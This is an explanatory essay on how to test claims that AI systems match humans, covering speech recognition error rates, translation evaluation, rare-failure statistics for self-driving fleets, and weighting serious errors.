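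A tester who treats "no significant difference" as a match has an incentive to run a small test, because small tests are more likely to miss a real difference. Suppose people get 6% of words wrong and the machine gets 7.5% wrong, a quarter more. With ten speakers, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 3.4 points, so the difference is not significant. With 100 speakers, the interval is 1.0 to 2.0 points, and the machine is clearly worse. The machine would fail a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin in both cases, because both intervals extend above one point.

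Collecting more data doesn't fix a test that is bad at telling good work from poor work. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". An ordinary trial that lacks it makes a useful drug look useless, but in a non-inferiority trial the same flaw can make a poor drug look as good as the standard one. Errors in the reference transcripts can have this effect in tests of speech recognition. If people get 2% of words wrong and the machine gets 4% wrong, and transcript errors add 3 points to both, the measured rates are 5% and 7%. The machine then seems to make 40% more errors than people instead of twice as many, and could pass a test that allows it 50% more.

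Medical researchers can check whether a trial is able to detect real differences between treatments (its assay sensitivity) by giving a third group of patients a placebo. Someone testing a speech recogniser could similarly include an older one known to be worse than human transcribers. If the test can't distinguish the old recogniser from the transcribers, its results shouldn't count as evidence that the new one has matched them.

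### Everyday and customer speech

Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, argued that the announcements of 2016 and 2017 did not hold for most users. He collected these error rates for recognisers from other people's measurements:

| Speech | WER |
|---|---|
| YouTube clips, June 2022 | 10–14% |
| Podcasts by native speakers, 2020 | 14–18% |
| Speakers with no speech disorder | 16–23% |
| Non-native speakers | 32–59% |
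| Speakers with a speech disorder | 78–89% |

These error rates show that a system's result on Switchboard is a poor guide to how well it handles other speech. They don't show how far machines were behind people, because Beaver gives no human error rates for the same recordings. People also find unfamiliar accents and disordered speech hard to understand, so some of these gaps might disappear in a proper comparison with people, but surely not all of them.

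*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared speech recognisers with native Dutch listeners on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. Overall the recognisers did about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better. The results are preliminary, and a different selection of test items could have changed the conclusion, because the recognisers' error rates on the selected items differed from those on the full collections. Still, the study shows that a recogniser can match people even when its error rate on difficult speech is high.

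In other direct comparisons, people did better. *A Comparison of Online Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and the Nonverbal Responses* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested five automatic services on video calls from medical training and found that human transcripts were more accurate than all of them. YouTube's service was the best of the five. The services tested are now seven years old, so we can't infer from this result how current products would do.

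*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports that transcription software had an error rate of 5.14% on 600 clips of American religious radio. A second person transcribed 100 of the clips and differed from the first on 2.57% of words. The paper calls the gap modest and concludes that the software approaches human agreement. But the software's error rate was twice the rate of disagreement between the two people, and it would fail a test with any margin smaller than 2.57 percentage points. The software's rate also covers all 600 clips, while the human rate covers only 100. Scoring the software on those 100 clips would give a fair comparison and an interval for the difference.

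For customer service calls, there is a machine error rate but no human one. Szymański and colleagues found that three commercial recognisers got 16.5%, 17.9% and 21.0% of the customers' words wrong. The best of them would be within one percentage point of people only if people got at least 15.5% wrong, well above the 11.3% that Microsoft's vendor got wrong on CallHome. The products of 2020 had therefore probably not reached human level on these calls.

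Recognisers have improved since then. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition*, the best system on the *Open ASR Leaderboard* now gets 5–12% of words wrong on its spontaneous speech collections. If it did as well on customer calls, it could be close to human level or past it. But the seven widely used recognisers that Tay and colleagues tested on spontaneous English got an average of 19.9% of words wrong, so we can't assume that a system with a good leaderboard score will do as well on other speech. A company could settle whether a recogniser matches people on its own calls by hiring transcribers for a few hundred of them. The transcribers would need to hear the complete calls, as the recogniser does.

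### Translation, where there is no single right answer

Two good translators will often translate the same sentence differently, so counting differences from a reference translation doesn't work well. Testers instead ask people to rate translations or choose the better of two. Raters have traditionally judged fluency (whether the language is correct and natural) and adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning of the original).

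In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating between Chinese and English. Warner's *The Great Gap* quotes their definition of parity, which required "no statistically significant difference" between the quality scores of machine and human translations. As with speech, the weakness of this definition is that a test with too few translations or inconsistent raters is more likely to find no difference.

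Researchers at the University of Zurich repeated the evaluation with complete documents. Raters preferred the machine's translation 50% of the time when they saw isolated sentences, but only 37% of the time when they saw whole documents. A machine can translate every sentence acceptably and still use two names for the same product, or translate "she" as if it referred to the wrong person. Raters who see one sentence at a time can't notice these errors, so a sentence-by-sentence test isn't sensitive enough to find the difference between machine and human translation.

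The result of a parity test also depends on sample size. Suppose the 37% came from 40 documents, each judged once, with no ties. The 95% interval would be 22% to 52%, which includes 50%, so by Microsoft's definition the machine would have reached parity despite losing almost two comparisons in three. With 200 documents, the interval would be 30% to 44%, which excludes 50%, so the machine would not have reached parity. A tester could instead claim parity only if the whole interval lay above a threshold such as 45%. If raters had no preference, this test would need nearly 800 documents for an 80% chance of passing. Adding sentences from the same documents would help much less, because a translator's choices in one sentence affect the next.

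The choice of texts and raters can also favour the machine. If the Chinese text in a test was translated from English, it probably follows English wording more closely than text by a Chinese author, and is easier to translate back. Professional translators are likely to notice errors that other bilingual raters miss, particularly in fluent text. Christopher Kurz, who manages translation at the wind turbine maker ENERCON, told Warner that machines should meet the standards that apply to human translators, such as following a client's style guide. He doubted that machines could do this. Translation systems can now take such instructions, so a current test should give the machine and the translator the same ones.

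Current results, such as the 82% approval rate for Lara 3, often lack a human score for comparison. Suppose the reviewers had also judged human translations, without knowing which were which, and approved 85% of them. With 300 independent texts from each source, the 95% confidence interval for the machine's 3-point shortfall would run from about −3 to +9 points. If the test allowed a shortfall of up to 5 points, the machine would fail because the interval extends beyond that limit. The reviewers would have to judge many more texts to find out whether the true shortfall was within 5 points.

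The test also has to stay difficult enough to reveal a difference between the system and people. Parity on the easier texts that the WMT contest used before 2025 would not have shown parity on literature or error-filled speech transcripts.

### Rare failures

Speech recognisers make errors in almost every conversation, but a car can drive for years without a serious crash. A tester may then have no failures to count. If a system has had none in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. It comes from finding the failure rate p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

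(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np = −ln 0.05 = 3.0. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, we can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this to road deaths. People in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover

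3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) = 275 million miles

without a single death to show that its rate is no higher. A margin doesn't help much. If we accepted a death rate up to 20% above the human one, the fleet would still need 229 million miles. With the stricter 2.5% error rate that drug regulators use, it would need about 340 million miles even without a margin.

A safe fleet can easily fail this test, because one death is enough:

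| Fleet's true death rate | Chance of no deaths in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| Same as people's | 5% |
| Half of people's | 22% |
| A tenth of people's | 74% |

The test can continue after a death if the tester planned for one. With one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to show the same thing, and with two it needs about 580 million. A fleet that is really twice as safe as people needs a test of about 1.8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing. These figures assume that the software stays the same. If the developer updates it every month, the older miles count only if the new version is at least as safe, which the developer would have to show separately.

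Testers can get an answer sooner by counting more frequent events, such as crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag. If people had one such crash per million miles (an invented rate), 3 million miles without one would be enough. But a system that avoids most of these less severe crashes won't necessarily avoid the same share of fatal ones, which tend to happen at higher speeds.

The human baseline has to come from similar roads. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on motorways, and drive equally far on both, so their average is 2.5. A fleet of robot taxis that does 90% of its driving on city streets has 3 crashes per million miles. That is above the human average, but people driving the same mix of roads would have 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, so the fleet has 19% fewer crashes than they would. The same mistake would make a system that people use mainly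 on motorways look safer than it is. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, therefore compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the cities it serves. Even within one city, the taxis may drive on different streets, at different times and in better weather than other cars.

Human crashes are harder to count than those of driverless cars. Drivers often don't report a scraped bumper, while a driverless car records every contact. If people report half of their minor crashes, a reported rate of 4 per million miles means a true rate of 8. A driverless fleet with a rate of 6 would be worse than the reported human rate but better than the true one, so the result depends on an estimate of how many crashes go unreported. The problem is smaller for crashes that set off an airbag or seriously injure someone, because fewer go unreported.

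When a person supervises driver-assistance software, such as Tesla's, the crash rate measures the software and the person together. A low rate may mean that the software is good or that the person often prevented a crash. Developers and users therefore also count how often the driver takes over, but this is a poor substitute for a crash rate because it doesn't measure how many takeovers prevented a crash. Suppose drivers take over once every 500 miles. If one takeover in 1,000 prevents a crash, the software alone would crash once every 500,000 miles, which is slightly better than the human rate that Patel quoted, one mistake per 400,000 miles. If one takeover in 100 prevents a crash, the software alone would crash once every 50,000 miles, which is eight times worse than the human rate. Takeover counts also leave out crashes that happen because the driver trusted the software and didn't take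 over.

### When equal error rates hide worse errors

A machine can match people's error rate and still do more harm, because some errors matter much more than others. In this invented example, people and the machine both have a word error rate of 6%:

| Per 1,000 words | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless errors | 58 | 50 |
| Wrong names, numbers or addresses | 2 | 10 |
| Total errors | 60 | 60 |
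| Cost, if a wrong name or number is 20 times as bad | 98 | 250 |

The machine's errors do about two and a half times as much damage as people's. The weight of 20 is arbitrary, but the machine does more damage as long as wrong names and numbers are at all worse than harmless errors.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined telephone company and shop conversations with real voice agents, and found that recognition errors fell mainly on names, numbers, and web and email addresses. The system often misheard phone numbers even when customers gave them in the format it had asked for. It then asked customers to repeat the number, and transferred more of them to human staff. It also got some customers' names wrong even after they spelled them out. A parity test would need to know how often people make such errors on the same calls, which the study doesn't report.

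Invented sentences are a more serious problem. According to the data company Kili Technology, a study of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper found them in about 1% of transcripts, and 38% of those contained something explicitly harmful, or about four transcripts in every thousand. Adding an invented ten-word sentence to one in 100 recordings of 100 words raises the word error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, well within a margin of half a point. Human transcribers also add words that nobody said, but on Switchboard these were mostly short, common ones.

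A tester can set separate margins for the overall error rate and for serious errors, and require the machine to meet both. This doesn't make a false finding of parity more likely, because the machine has to pass both tests. It does make a good machine more likely to fail. If the machine has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. The test for serious errors may also need to be large. To show with 95% confidence that invented sentences occur in fewer than one in 1,000 recordings, the tester needs about 3,000 recordings without a single case, according to the rule of three.

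Testers also have to decide which errors are serious. *WER is Unaware* (2025) describes a way to do this for conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers paired each patient statement with the recogniser's version and included the previous two turns from the doctor and one from the patient, so that a reviewer could judge whether an error changed the clinical meaning. Writing "no" instead of "now", for example, might be harmless in one answer but reverse the meaning of another. For a parity test, reviewers should judge human transcripts in the same way, without knowing which transcripts a machine produced.

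A transcript can get every word right and still leave out something important. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 voice systems on calls in which the sound itself, such as a second voice, should change what the system does. Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background events. Systems that process the sound directly can do better, and the leading ones recognised most of these cues about as often as human volunteers did, with scores of 0.77 and 0.79 after correcting for guessing. But they often carried out the caller's routine request even when they had recognised a cue that should have stopped them. A parity test for a voice agent therefore has to compare the agent with people on both how well they understand the same calls and what they do in response.
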